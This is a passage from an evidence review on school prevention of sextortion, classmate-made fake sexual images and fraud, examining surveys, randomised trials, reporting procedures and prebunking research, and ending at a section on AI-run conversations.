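To tell whether a rise in reports reflects more abuse or more victims seeking help, researchers need regions without the campaign and a count of victims that doesn't rely on reports. They could choose at random which regions get the adverts first, then survey pupils anonymously in all of them. The survey would ask whether anyone had threatened to share a sexual picture of them, whom they told and how soon, and whether they paid. If the campaign encourages victims to seek help, reports should rise more in the campaign regions, while the number of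 threats recorded in the survey should be similar across regions. If the crime is growing, threats should rise in every region.

The survey would have to be large. Suppose that 2.5% of pupils receive a threat in a year, and that a campaign cuts the share of those victims who get no offline support from 53% to 40%. The share of all pupils who are threatened and get no offline support would then fall from about 1.3% to 1%. Detecting that drop would take about 17,000 pupils in each group, before allowing for similarities between pupils in the same region. That is a lot for a school trial, but feasible for a national campaign.

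Services could learn something more cheaply by asking each user when the threats began, whether they had already paid and where they had heard of the service. Fearless advertised mainly in Scotland, so if Report Remove recorded where users lived, researchers could have compared reports from Scotland and the rest of Britain before and after the campaign.

### Whether knowledge takes away the offender's power

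In the master's thesis *Knowledge, control, and strangers*, Memorey (2025) analysed 150 prevention resources from Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the United States and found that they commonly present knowledge as power. Brook applies this idea to sextortion, arguing that the offender's power starts to collapse once a young person understands the scheme and knows that help is available.

The claim is more plausible for sextortion than for grooming, because a groomed child may not want the relationship to end, while a blackmailed boy wants to be free of the blackmailer. He keeps paying because he believes that exposure is certain, that it would ruin his life, and that nobody can help. A teacher can challenge all of these beliefs beforehand. Brook describes a 14-year-old Scout who was targeted by an offender during a national gathering and went straight to his father. This is encouraging,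 but one case cannot show whether earlier teaching led him to do so.

Young people also have to be able to use this knowledge when they are ashamed and panicking. In the older survey that Fight the New Drug summarises, 84% of victims who did not tell family or friends gave shame or embarrassment as a reason. According to Brook, some young people fear losing their phone more than they fear the offender.

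The Scottish groups described another obstacle, fear of arrest, which worried them more than embarrassment. Many had had lessons at school on sexting whose main message was that sending, receiving or sharing nudes is illegal, so they assumed that a victim who went to the police would face charges.

Lessons can reassure pupils that they won't be in trouble, but the reassurance has to be true. When a British police youth account posted material from Think Before You Share on Instagram, several people commented that officers had blamed them or done nothing when they reported abuse. One said police had threatened to prosecute them after a groomer told them to send nudes. These are unverified comments from people who chose to reply, but a school should check how its local police treat victims before making that promise.

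Understanding the scheme helps least when the blackmailer is someone the victim knows. A former boyfriend can send the picture to the whole year group. In Thorn's sample, a third of the victims who knew the offender in person said the offender had carried out a threat. Telling someone is still the right advice, but a victim in this position needs help dealing with the consequences if the picture spreads, not an assurance that the threat is empty.

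To prepare pupils for strangers who use sextortion to get money, lessons should spend less time explaining the crime and more time practising the response. Pupils could decide in advance whom they would tell, as WHO advises, and draft the message to that person while they are calm enough to find the words. NCMEC already has an interactive resource on sextortion, No Escape Room, and has added a discussion guide for parents (NCMEC, 2026). Trials most need to test whether this kind of practice leads victims to speak up sooner.

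## Preventing fake sexual images among pupils

Young people who never send sexual pictures are harder to blackmail, but hardly any safer from fake ones, because a fake can be made from an ordinary photograph, such as a team photo on the school website or one taken at lunch. Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traces of Abuse* that making one no longer takes editing skills. A private account keeps out strangers but usually not classmates, since they tend to be among the friends who can see it.

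The person who makes a fake sexual image of a pupil is often a classmate. *How Schools Can Prepare for Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (Banerji and Solis, 2025) reports that in 2024 more than half a dozen American schools had to deal with fake sexual images of girls that male classmates had made and shared. A girl whose real picture leaks can often work out who had it, but anyone who has seen her photographs could have made a fake, so the school may depend on other pupils to say where it came from.

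All this shifts the focus of the lesson from possible victims to possible makers and everyone who receives the picture. Most of these people are in the classroom, so schools can reach them more easily than they can reach adult groomers.

### How common fake images are

In a Thorn survey in late 2025, 4% of American teenagers said they had been victims of fake nudes, and 2% said they had made one of somebody else. Thorn's survey a year earlier, published as *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), had similar results. Results elsewhere vary widely, from a low figure for Brazilian adolescents (Agência Brasil, 2026) to a very high one from a Save the Children study in Spain (Thykjaer, 2025). Children of the Digital Age's *Sexual Deepfakes in Schools and the Challenges of Reporting Abuse* (2026) describes a survey in which SaferNet Brasil, an online safety organisation, also asked who had made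 such images.

| Survey as reported by | Who answered | Victims | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 Americans aged 13–17 | 4% | 2% |
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | 6% | 2% |
| Agência Brasil | Adolescents in Brazil | 3% | no figure |
| Thykjaer | Over 1,000 Spaniards aged 18–21, about their childhood | about 20% | no figure |
| Children of the Digital Age | 679 Brazilians, mostly aged 16–21 | 5.3% | 62 of 501 boys, none of 91 girls |

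In a school of 1,000 teenagers, Thorn's latest figures would mean about 40 victims of fake sexual images and 20 pupils who had made them. The Spanish rate would mean 200 victims, but 97% of the people in that survey also reported some form of online sexual abuse before 18, which suggests that the survey defined abuse very broadly or attracted people who had abuse to report. SaferNet's respondents were not a representative sample either, so its figure for boys is a reason for concern but not a reliable estimate of how common the problem is.

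SaferNet also traced 17 incidents in Brazilian schools, with at least 222 victims, all girls or women, including some teachers. In Thorn's latest survey, more boys (5%) than girls (2%) said they had been victims, but that gap comes from roughly ten respondents, and the question also covered fakes made by strangers, including blackmailers. Lessons should deal openly with boys who degrade girls, without implying that only girls are victims.

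### How ready schools are

In a national survey in September 2024, over half of the 1,100 American teachers, principals and district leaders said they had received no training on deepfakes or that their training was poor (Education Week, 2024). Two years later, many educators still know too little about the risk, according to a survey by the same research centre reported in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026).

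Schools have told pupils little about deepfakes. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, 19% of students said their school had explained what deepfakes are, and 15% said it had explained whom to tell about a real or fake sexual image (Education Week, 2024). 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* reports that 60% of teachers had not heard of their school or district sharing procedures for such cases with staff. Teachers were also less likely than students to know of a deepfake of someone connected with their school in the past school year (29% against 40%), according to EdCal's *Survey* (2025), which included fakes that were not sexual.

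In Britain, two in five headteachers say they have dealt with someone misusing or manipulating pupils' images or using them for blackmail (Lucas, 2026, *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images*). Under half say their school's photo consent process covers AI fakes. A school that publishes pupils' portraits with their full names should change that practice before it teaches pupils about what they post.

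### Pupils who might make one

Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, note that adolescents who make fake sexual images of their peers often don't understand the full consequences. But most young people already know the basics. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 84% thought a fake nude harms the person it shows, and 78% of teenagers knew that it is illegal for a minor to make one of another minor. Lessons still have to reach those who don't know this, including many boys. In the SaferNet survey, 62% of boys were certain that making a fake sexual image of someone without consent is a crime, compared with 87% of girls.

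Among people in Thorn's 2024 survey who saw no harm in fake sexual images, the most common reason, given by only 28%, was that the picture isn't real. Thorn asked the 194 people who saw no harm, or thought it depended, what might change their minds. The most common answers were that viewers might believe the image (40%) and that it would be impossible to remove from the internet (33%). Teachers can use both points because they are usually true. They can also cite research by the British charity Internet Matters, in which over half of teenagers thought a fake would be worse than a real image (Quinn, in *Teens Now Fear Deepfakes More Than Real Nudes*).

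Facts won't do much for a boy who knows that making these images is wrong and does it to make his friends laugh. He needs to practise responding when someone in the group chat suggests it, including how to back out without losing the friendship. It may also help to tell pupils how few of their peers do this. In 2023, 11% of American minors told Thorn they thought friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, while 2% of teenagers later admitted to making one. Some makers will have lied, and many pupils may know of the same maker, but a boy who thinks everybody does it is probably wrong. The teacher has no reason to name or demonstrate the apps.

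No trial seems to have tested whether any lesson reduces the making of fake sexual images. If 2% of pupils without the lesson made such an image during the study, and the lesson cut that share by a quarter, a trial would need about 10,800 pupils in each group to detect the difference, before allowing for similarities between classmates.

The evidence for teaching pupils not to make fake sexual images therefore comes from trials on other kinds of abuse. Miller, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *An Athletic Coach-Delivered Middle School Gender Violence Prevention Program*, randomised 41 American middle schools. In some, coaches gave their boys' teams short, regular talks on respecting girls and on speaking up when others are abusive. A year later, boys on those teams were more likely than boys in the other schools to report stepping in, and those who had ever dated were less likely to report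 abusing a partner. The second result comes from a subgroup and from boys' own accounts, and hitting or controlling a girlfriend is a different act from faking a sexual image of a girl at school. Still, the trial shows that an adult whom boys already respect can change how they treat girls. The small reductions in cyberbullying that Shi and colleagues found are consistent with this.

### Pupils who receive one

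Far more pupils will receive a fake image than make one, and how far it spreads depends on what they do. If a boy sends one to ten classmates and each recipient forwards it to 1.2 others on average, about 100 pupils will have it after five rounds of forwarding. A lesson that prevents a quarter of the forwarding would lower the average to 0.9 and the total to about 47. A post to a group chat of 200 people reaches them without any forwarding, so the useful response there is to report it quickly.

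The instructions to pupils can be short. WeProtect Global Alliance advises young people never to forward sexual images of others, whether fake or real. This wording is better than a rule about fakes alone, because pupils can't always tell the difference. In Thorn's latest survey, 13% of teenagers weren't sure whether they had seen a fake nude of another minor. A lesson should add that pupils shouldn't save the picture, and that they should tell a named member of staff and let the victim know they are on her side, since she may not know the picture exists until a friend tells her.

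Some schools hope pupils will also challenge each other. Jeff Wardle, principal of Buffalo Grove High School in Illinois, wants them to be brave enough to say "we don't do that here" (Banerji, 2026, *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*). Speaking up is much harder than not forwarding an image, especially for a pupil with little standing in the group. A lesson that treats it as the only decent response may leave most of the class feeling that they have failed.

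No trial seems to have tested bystander lessons on fake images, so the evidence here also comes from programmes on other problems. The most encouraging is for a programme called Green Dot. *RCT Testing Bystander Effectiveness to Reduce Violence* (Coker, Bush and colleagues, 2017) tested it by randomising 26 high schools in Kentucky. Trained staff first gave talks to all pupils, then coached pupils whom others looked up to on how to notice trouble and step in. By the third and fourth years, about a fifth fewer pupils reported committing sexual violence in the Green Dot schools than in the others. A single assembly can't be expected to have a similar effect.

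Other results are weaker. *Effects of Bystander Programs on the Prevention of Sexual Assault among Adolescents and College Students* (Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith, 2019) pooled the trials and found that participants stepped in more often for some months, but the gain had faded by six months. It found no clear effect on how many people committed assault. Shi and colleagues found no meaningful change in bystander involvement in cyberbullying. The study of Korean lessons on digital sexual violence, which is the closest in subject, found that pupils became more confident about stepping in only under a lenient statistical test.

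It is hard to predict how these findings carry over to fake images. Someone at a party can interrupt an assault before it happens, but a fake image already exists when it reaches a pupil's phone. However, declining to forward it takes no courage, and the pupil can do so without anyone noticing. If bystander lessons work for fake images at all, they will probably work by slowing the spread.

### Pupils who are in the picture

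Victims can do little to prevent a fake, so their part of the lesson should cover what happens afterwards. They need to hear that they did nothing wrong and that they don't have to prove the picture is fake to get help, because victims, as one 15-year-old girl told Thorn, "have no way to prove that". They should also know that removal services such as Report Remove and Take It Down accept fakes as well as real pictures. If someone demands something in return for not sharing the image, the advice on sextortion applies.

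Thorn's 2024 survey included 82 victims of fake nudes. About 60% had used an online tool, such as blocking or reporting, and 57% had sought help offline, leaving 43% who had not. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a lesson could help.

The Cochrane review found that school lessons on sexual abuse may lead more children to disclose it. This is the nearest evidence on whether lessons would lead more victims of fake sexual images to report them, but it rests on very few cases and concerns younger children. A victim of a fake also has an unusual reason to keep quiet, since the person she reports may be a friend and she will see his friends the next morning. Children of the Digital Age adds that a child may trust her teacher and still doubt that the school can handle the report, or fear that staff will talk.

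### What a school needs before the first lesson

Only 19% of the young Brazilians in SaferNet's survey thought their school would know how to respond to a sexual deepfake. Those who thought their school was unprepared worried that staff would blame the victim or fail to understand the technology.

Teaching pupils to report fake sexual images can do more harm than not teaching them if staff don't know how to handle the reports. Suppose a lesson persuades a 14-year-old to tell her form teacher. The teacher has no instructions, so he asks her to send him the picture and emails it to two colleagues. By lunchtime the boy she named knows that she reported him. The school has her spend the afternoon in the library, saying it is for her own comfort, while he stays in class. Three more people now have the image, and everyone in her year has seen how she was treated for following the advice.

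A New York trial offers some support for putting procedures first. In *Shifting Boundaries*, Taylor, Stein and colleagues (2013) randomised 30 middle schools to classroom lessons on dating violence and harassment, to measures across the school building, to both or to neither. The building measures included posters on reporting, more staff in places that pupils had marked on maps as unsafe, and written agreements that kept one pupil away from another. Six months later, pupils reported less sexual violence in schools that had used the building measures, with or without lessons, but not in schools that had used lessons alone. The trial predates fake images, and staff can monitor a hallway more easily than a group chat, so the result supports putting procedures first in general but not any particular procedure.

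Pupils need to know which person to tell, and who the deputy is if that person is away or implicated. Wardle's school has an associate principal who can act on reports quickly. Kristin Woelfel of CDT, whom Banerji interviewed, argues that the first reaction a victim meets can shape how she recovers, so every adult at the school, including the bus driver, needs to know what to say. Bystanders need a way to report anonymously. The school should also promise not to punish pupils merely for receiving the picture if they report it promptly, because witnesses will otherwise stay silent.

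Copying a fake sexual image of a pupil to keep as evidence can be a crime, even for a teacher with good intentions. *Sharing nudes and semi-nudes*, the UK Council for Internet Safety's advice for schools, was updated in 2024 to cover AI-made images. It tells staff not to view, copy, save or forward a picture, and not to ask a pupil to send or delete it. Staff can instead write down the account names, the times, the app, any link, and who says they received the image. The most useful evidence is on the maker's device. Wyss and colleagues list the editing software, the original photographs and copies of the result. A teacher who makes a pupil wipe his phone may destroy the only proof of who made the image, and one who searches it herself may cause other problems, so the police should handle the phone if the case is serious enough.

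**Removal.** Staff should sit with the victim while she or her parents ask for the image to be removed, so that the school never handles the file. She may not have a copy of a fake, and she shouldn't have to look for one. A link or an account name lets the platform find it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act (a 2025 law, separate from the service of the same name) requires social media companies to remove such images within 48 hours of a verified request. No law or service can remove copies that pupils have saved to their phones.

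Children of the Digital Age notes that rumours and sexual comments may continue long after a fake image is gone. The victim needs one adult who checks on her for weeks. If anyone has to change class or seat, it should be the pupil responsible. The school should tell her parents that taking away her phone would punish her for asking for help.

**Discipline.** Schools need rules on deepfakes before the first case. Daniel Krause, principal of another Illinois high school, told Banerji that his district had added a definition of deepfakes to its cyberbullying policy so that nobody could argue it didn't apply. Fair rules distinguish between a pupil who makes an image, one who shares it widely, and a 12-year-old who forwards it once and then admits it. They also require more proof than a screenshot, since pupils can fake messages too. In PBS's *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem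 for schools*, Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center urges schools to explain such policies to pupils so that they don't think staff are oblivious.

Wardle also holds "reentry meetings", in which a suspended pupil and the person he harmed talk before they share a classroom again. These may help some victims but humiliate others. There seems to be no evidence on how they work in cases of fake sexual images, so a school that offers them should let the victim refuse without giving a reason.

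### What the rules require

England has some of the most specific requirements. The Department for Education's revised guidance on relationships, sex and health education, published in July 2025, has been compulsory for schools since September 2026. Secondary schools must teach how people use deepfakes to do harm, and that it is a crime to make, keep or forward a sexual image of anyone under 18, including an AI-generated one. Pupils must also learn how to get help if somebody has shared a picture of them, and that they won't be in trouble with the school or the police for seeking it. This corrects older lessons on sexting that left victims afraid of arrest. The guidance sets out the content but lets each school choose its own lessons, so a school can comply with a single slide about the law.

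A 2025 Illinois law directs schools to update their cyberbullying policies to address deepfakes, but how much pupils hear about deepfakes depends on the principal. Krause planned to raise the subject in his safety talks to students, and Wardle in a presentation for parents.

Ireland's Bí Cineálta procedures, which have applied since September 2025, require schools to prevent and address bullying, including cyberbullying, sexist bullying and sexual harassment. A fake sexual image fits all three, but Children of the Digital Age warns against handling it only as bullying, because it may also call for a child protection referral or a police investigation.

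A school that meets its legal duty can check fairly cheaply whether its teaching helps by adding two questions to an anonymous yearly survey, about whether pupils have received a fake sexual image of someone at the school and what they did with it. The answers won't prove that the lesson caused a change, but they will show whether pupils are still forwarding the images and whether they tell the contact named on the school's poster.

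## Prebunking and training against fraud

Most scams need the victim to do something, such as send money or type in a password, so teaching potential victims can do more to prevent fraud than to prevent faked pictures, which a classmate can make without the girl's involvement. Many newer fraud lessons use prebunking. Researchers have tested fraud training on far more people than any lesson on grooming, but nearly all of them were adults, so the results are indirect evidence for schools.

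### How prebunking works

Prebunking comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire introduced in 1961. McGuire reasoned that people who have seen a weak version of a misleading argument, and learned what is wrong with it, should resist the full version better, much as a vaccinated body resists a virus.

A lesson built on this theory can have four steps. The teacher first warns pupils that people will try to trick them, which gives them a reason to pay attention. The teacher then shows a weakened example, such as a message promising a free phone to anyone who pays the delivery fee within ten minutes. The example is weak because the class can see the trick and nobody's money is at stake. Next, the teacher refutes it by naming the technique, false urgency, and explaining that the deadline is there to stop people from checking. Finally, pupils practise deciding how to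 answer new messages. A short video can cover the first three steps, but practice needs a game, a simulation or a class.

*ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) describes a mobile game against scams in India and argues for teaching techniques instead of particular scams. Scammers change their stories quickly, but they keep using the same few kinds of pressure. The game covers urgency, appeals to authority, small first requests that lead to larger ones, faked popularity, strong emotions and appeals to duty. A pupil who has learned to notice small first requests might spot one when a job offer requires a registration fee, or when an online friend asks for a selfie and then for something more revealing. Lessons only about fake parcel messages would not prepare the pupil for either.

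Experimental evidence also supports teaching about urgency in fraudulent messages. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* cites a study in which time limits in such messages made college students more likely to respond.

Honest people use these techniques too, so a lesson on them could make pupils suspicious of everyone. Shops set deadlines, teachers have authority, and charities appeal to duty. Suppose a teenager gets 100 offers and requests in a month, five of them scams. If a lesson raises the share of scams she spots from 60% to 80%, she avoids one more scam. If it also raises the share of genuine messages she rejects from 10% to 20%, she rejects nine or ten more genuine ones. A good test of prebunking must therefore include genuine messages as well as fake ones.

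### The evidence from misinformation

Most research on prebunking is about misleading news. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) tested a 19-second video on Instagram users in Britain aged 18 to 34. The video warned that some posts use fear to manipulate people and gave a weakened example, a fake headline linking yoga to cancer. Between one and ten days later, a poll in users' feeds asked them to identify the technique in a made-up headline. About 60% of the video group chose the correct answer from two options, compared with 38% of the comparison group, a gap of 21 percentage points. Five months later the gap was 22 points.

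That is a large gap for such a short video, but the method probably exaggerates it. Instagram's advertising system does not allow full random assignment, and only people who had watched at least half of the video could get the poll. To collect 403 answers from each group, the researchers targeted about 45,000 people in the video group and 188,000 in the comparison group. People in the video group were therefore about four times as likely to answer, perhaps because they were already more interested in the subject. The five-month poll probably reached different people from the first one, and the two groups again responded at different rates.

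The poll also had only one question, about a manipulative headline, so viewers who had become suspicious of all headlines would have done just as well as viewers who had learned to tell manipulative headlines from others.

A larger study avoided that problem by using both manipulative and ordinary content. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, surveyed 19,735 people to test three videos on scapegoating, taking things out of context and discrediting. The videos helped viewers distinguish manipulative from ordinary content and improved their decisions about what to share. Effect sizes ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38, meaning that an average viewer would outscore 53% to 65% of people who had not seen the video. The 50-second videos gave more consistent results than the 20-second ones.

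Evidence on how people behave after prebunking is much weaker. For *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran two advertising campaigns on Twitter, now X, showing some users a prebunking video about emotional manipulation and others an unrelated video. They found no meaningful change in what users posted or shared. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of each group's posts with links led to unreliable news sites.

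Only about 7.5% of the people targeted are likely to have seen the video, so this does not show that it failed. Even if it had changed every viewer's behaviour by a tenth, the average for the whole group would have moved by less than 1%. Roozenbeek and colleagues also found that the results depended on how many hours they counted before and after the campaign. Some time windows produced significant effects in opposite directions, which is a good reason to distrust a field study whose researchers did not fix the window in advance.

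Studies have produced conflicting estimates of how long prebunking lasts. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefit of the video they used faded within 48 hours, far short of the five months found on Instagram. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes a 15-minute game whose benefit wore off after two months, but lasted for three when players took repeated tests. Forgetting seems to be a large part of the problem, and *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports that boosters aimed at memory help. This suggests that a few short quizzes spread over the year may work better for schools than one long session.

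Warning people about the source of a message may do less than teaching them about its content. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran two experiments with 1,223 people. Some read a warning that AI systems can repeat human biases and make things up, followed by a one-sided article on economics labelled as AI-written. The warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article afterwards did reduce its influence, but only the warning and correction together eliminated it. A pupil who has learned to distrust AI may still believe an AI-written message, so she also needs to consider what the sender wants her to do.

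### Fraud lessons tested with quizzes

Roy and colleagues tested their game on 3,000 people in India. One group played it for about 15 minutes, another watched official-style awareness videos and read safety tips for about 10 minutes, and a third played a simple game unrelated to scams. Everyone then judged ten interactive scenarios, five scams and five genuine.

Players of the anti-scam game became better at identifying scams than either of the other groups. Compared with the unrelated game, the anti-scam game had a moderate effect and the awareness material had a smaller one. The benefit lasted 21 days, when the researchers retested the two groups that had learned about scams. Both groups had also become more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards, but this had worn off by then. That is reassuring about side effects, though three weeks is a short follow-up.

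The trial gives stronger evidence for games over videos than for teaching techniques over teaching examples. The game differed from the videos in length, activity and practice as well as content, so any of these could explain the benefit. Roy and colleagues also drew on 31 victims' stories to design both the game and the test, so players may have done well because the test scams resembled those in the game. To show that learning carries over, they would have needed to test players on kinds of scam the game left out.

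*ImmuniFraug* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate simulation on 846 Chinese undergraduates. A language model with a voice and a face played the fraudster in one of ten common scams and put growing pressure on the student for up to five rounds. It then explained the techniques it had used and asked the student to reflect on their decisions. The comparison group read official material about the same type of scam.

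Students who used the simulation scored slightly higher on eight multiple-choice questions immediately afterwards than students who did the reading. The gain was 0.86 points on an average score of about 35, an effect size of 0.15. (The group averages Yuan and colleagues report differ by only 0.33, but that does not fit their own statistical test, so one of the averages is probably a misprint.) The platform assigned students at random, but only 391 completed the simulation, compared with 455 who completed the reading. If less careful students were more likely to give up on the simulation than on the reading, that alone could explain such a small gain.

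The students already knew a lot, since 92% had received anti-fraud education, which left little room for improvement. Yet 41% said they had experienced fraud, and those with earlier anti-fraud education did not score significantly higher than the 68 students without it. The simulation group reported very strong intentions to take protective measures, but Yuan and colleagues did not ask the other group about theirs. They also did not measure how either group responded to real scammers.

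Practice seems to make training effective. The Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes* describes an American study that assigned more than 1,000 people to one of four online trainings about scammers posing as trusted organisations. The only one that worked had people judge simulated scam emails. As in the Indian and Chinese tests, however, participants were asked to look for scams, whereas real scams reach people when they are thinking about something else.

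### What people do with imitation phishing emails

Phishing means sending messages that seem to come from a trusted sender, to get someone to open a harmful link or reveal a password. Many employers test their staff without warning by sending harmless imitations and recording who clicks. Staff who click are usually taken straight to a training page.

The largest recent randomised trial of phishing training found very little benefit. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation for eight months, randomly assigning them to one of four kinds of training page or a plain error message. On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower among trained staff than untrained staff. Which email staff received affected the click rate far more than training did.

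| Subject of the imitation email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked (range across the four kinds of training) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The result was weak partly because people did little of the training. Only those who clicked saw the page, and more than half of them left it within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on later emails than others in the interactive groups, but they may have been more careful already. People who completed several sessions of static text did worse than others. The annual security course required of all staff made no detectable difference, since those who had just finished it clicked about as often as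 those who had taken it a year before.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, trained staff before sending simulated phishing emails, so the training wasn't limited to people who clicked. They randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company to videos with a quiz, the same videos plus interactive exercises, or no training. Each employee received one email in the next three months, and neither kind of training significantly changed how often people clicked on it or reported it. The click rate was 7% for easy emails and 15% for hard ones.

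But the untrained group had only 462 people, because the company required most staff to take the training. If 10% of them clicked, chance alone could move the figure by almost three points in either direction. Rozema and Davis could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Ho and colleagues found. Together, the two trials make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

Studies without an untrained group report much better results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies through a year of imitation phishing emails and training. Unsafe actions fell from 8.5% to 4.2% in the first six months. But the study compared employees with their own earlier results, so the rate could have halved because later emails were easier to recognise as fake, even if nobody had learned anything. In the Californian trial, click rates ranged from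 under 2% to over 30% depending on the email.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large American university had sent to 19,341 staff. People who clicked on one email, and so saw a training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking itself raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The increase was larger when the next email used similar tricks, although learning from the first email should have made people less likely to fall for them.

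Training pages that used emotion or simple rules of thumb, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed this increase. Pages that showed the email with its warning signs marked slightly increased it further. This fits the idea of teaching general rules instead of dissecting one example. The university did not assign the pages at random, and everyone who clicked saw one, so the study can't show how they compare with no training.

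Schools that send imitation scams to pupils can avoid some of these problems by teaching everyone beforehand, not just those who click, and by sending the same message on the same day to classes that have not yet had the lesson. Without that comparison, a fall in clicks may only mean that the second message was less tempting.

### Whether people lose less money

The best evidence that education can reduce fraud comes from Uganda, where many people keep and send money through basic mobile phones. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 27,162 users. The training was an interactive audio story about a couple running a small business. Listeners heard calls from fraudsters, pressed keys to choose under time pressure what the characters should do, and heard what happened next. The training took about 18 minutes and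 taught listeners to "Stop, Check, Act", which meant breaking off contact, asking someone they trusted, and then refusing or reporting.

*How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud*, published by IPA, a research organisation that worked on the trial, reports that 5.7% of trained users had lost money to fraud in the previous six months, compared with 7.1% of untrained users. That is a fifth fewer victims, or one fewer for every 71 people trained. Trained users also shared their PIN and similar details less often (17.6% against 19.7%). They used mobile money more for saving, so the training does not seem to have put them off legitimate services.

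Trained users may have been too embarrassed to admit their losses in the survey, but this is less likely because complaints to the regulator rose among those who received text reminders. Bird and Mazer still found the effect six to nine months after the game, a much longer follow-up than in most prebunking studies.

The researchers sent the same text reminders to people who had not played the game, and found no significant improvement in their ability to deal with fraud. Bird and Mazer conclude that reminders activate skills people already have but do not create them. For schools, this is an argument for putting up posters after the lesson, not instead of it.

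Training does not always reduce fraud. IPA's *Evaluating Digital Fraud Prevention Methods for Small Businesses in Nigeria* found that short training programmes raised business owners' confidence without effectively preventing fraud, and may have made them overconfident. The Ugandan game may have done better because players practised, but the people and the scams also differed.

Brief information has sometimes produced a benefit that researchers could observe directly. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with US postal inspectors, among 2,253 people who had already fallen for postal scams. Some received a series of mailings that addressed the reasons people respond to scams and encouraged them to resist and report. Over the next four months, the share who responded to another postal scam was five percentage points lower in that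 group. Schools should not expect as large an effect from a general assembly, because the trial's participants had already proved vulnerable to the exact kind of scam the mailings covered.

The effects of short videos seem to fade. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021, *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*) ran a trial among 2,000 American adults that included a three-minute video on investment fraud. Roy and colleagues describe its effects as partly positive, and Bird and Mazer cite it among studies in which the effects of tips and warnings faded within months.

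A school that wants to teach about fraud could copy the Ugandan design at little cost. Pupils would follow a story about someone their own age, choose a response before a timer runs out, and find out what happens. They would all learn the same routine to use against every kind of scam. Uganda's result may not carry over to teenagers, who lose money in different ways, but the method is simple enough to test in a few schools.

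### From a false headline to someone the victim trusts

None of these trials tested prebunking against grooming or sextortion. The closest evidence comes from the 40-minute Spanish lesson, which had a promising but limited result. It combined a warning, a filmed example and writing advice, much as a prebunking lesson might.

Financial sextortion by strangers relies on urgency and a set routine, as other fraud does, so prebunking should carry over best to it. "Stop, Check, Act" fits it well, because a victim has to stop replying, tell someone and report. Practice under time pressure may help a boy remember this when he panics, but no classroom exercise can reproduce the fear that his friends will see the picture.

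Grooming is much less like a headline, which a reader sees once and usually has little reason to want to be true. A lonely 13-year-old may badly want her new friend to be genuine. Each of his messages may also be harmless on its own, so she has no single message to label as manipulation. If she mentions a warning from school, he can agree with it and claim to be the exception. Romance scams, including those in which a language model plays the partner, raise the same difficulty.

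Overconfidence is also more dangerous here. A pupil who gets full marks on a scam quiz may conclude that she would recognise a groomer, just as the Nigerian business owners seem to have concluded that they would recognise fraud. Teachers can guard against this by including a few examples that fool most of the class and by telling pupils that clever people get caught too.

A lesson on grooming should therefore focus on techniques that honest friends rarely use, such as asking a child to hide the friendship from her parents or asking for increasingly revealing pictures. Urgency is a less useful warning sign, because a groomer can wait. The lesson should also teach pupils what to do about each technique, such as telling a chosen adult whenever anyone online asks them to keep a secret. A pupil can follow that rule while still liking the person, whereas "watch out for groomers" only helps after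 she has decided that he is one.

Researchers could test whether learning to spot manipulation techniques in fraud helps children recognise grooming, without exposing anyone to an offender. They could randomly assign classes to a lesson that teaches about small first requests and secrecy using only fraud examples, or to an ordinary lesson on scams. Three months later, both groups would read several online conversations, some between real friends and some in which an adult slowly grooms a child. If the first group recognised more of the grooming without becoming more suspicious of the real friends, this would be the first direct evidence that the learning carries over to grooming, where it matters most for children, though only for recognition.

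## Which safety rules still work against AI

Many rules that schools teach, such as looking for spelling mistakes or asking for a video call, assume that an offender writes badly or can't fake a face. Which rules still work depends on how well AI-run conversations persuade people and whether young people can tell when AI is involved.

### A week of messages from an AI

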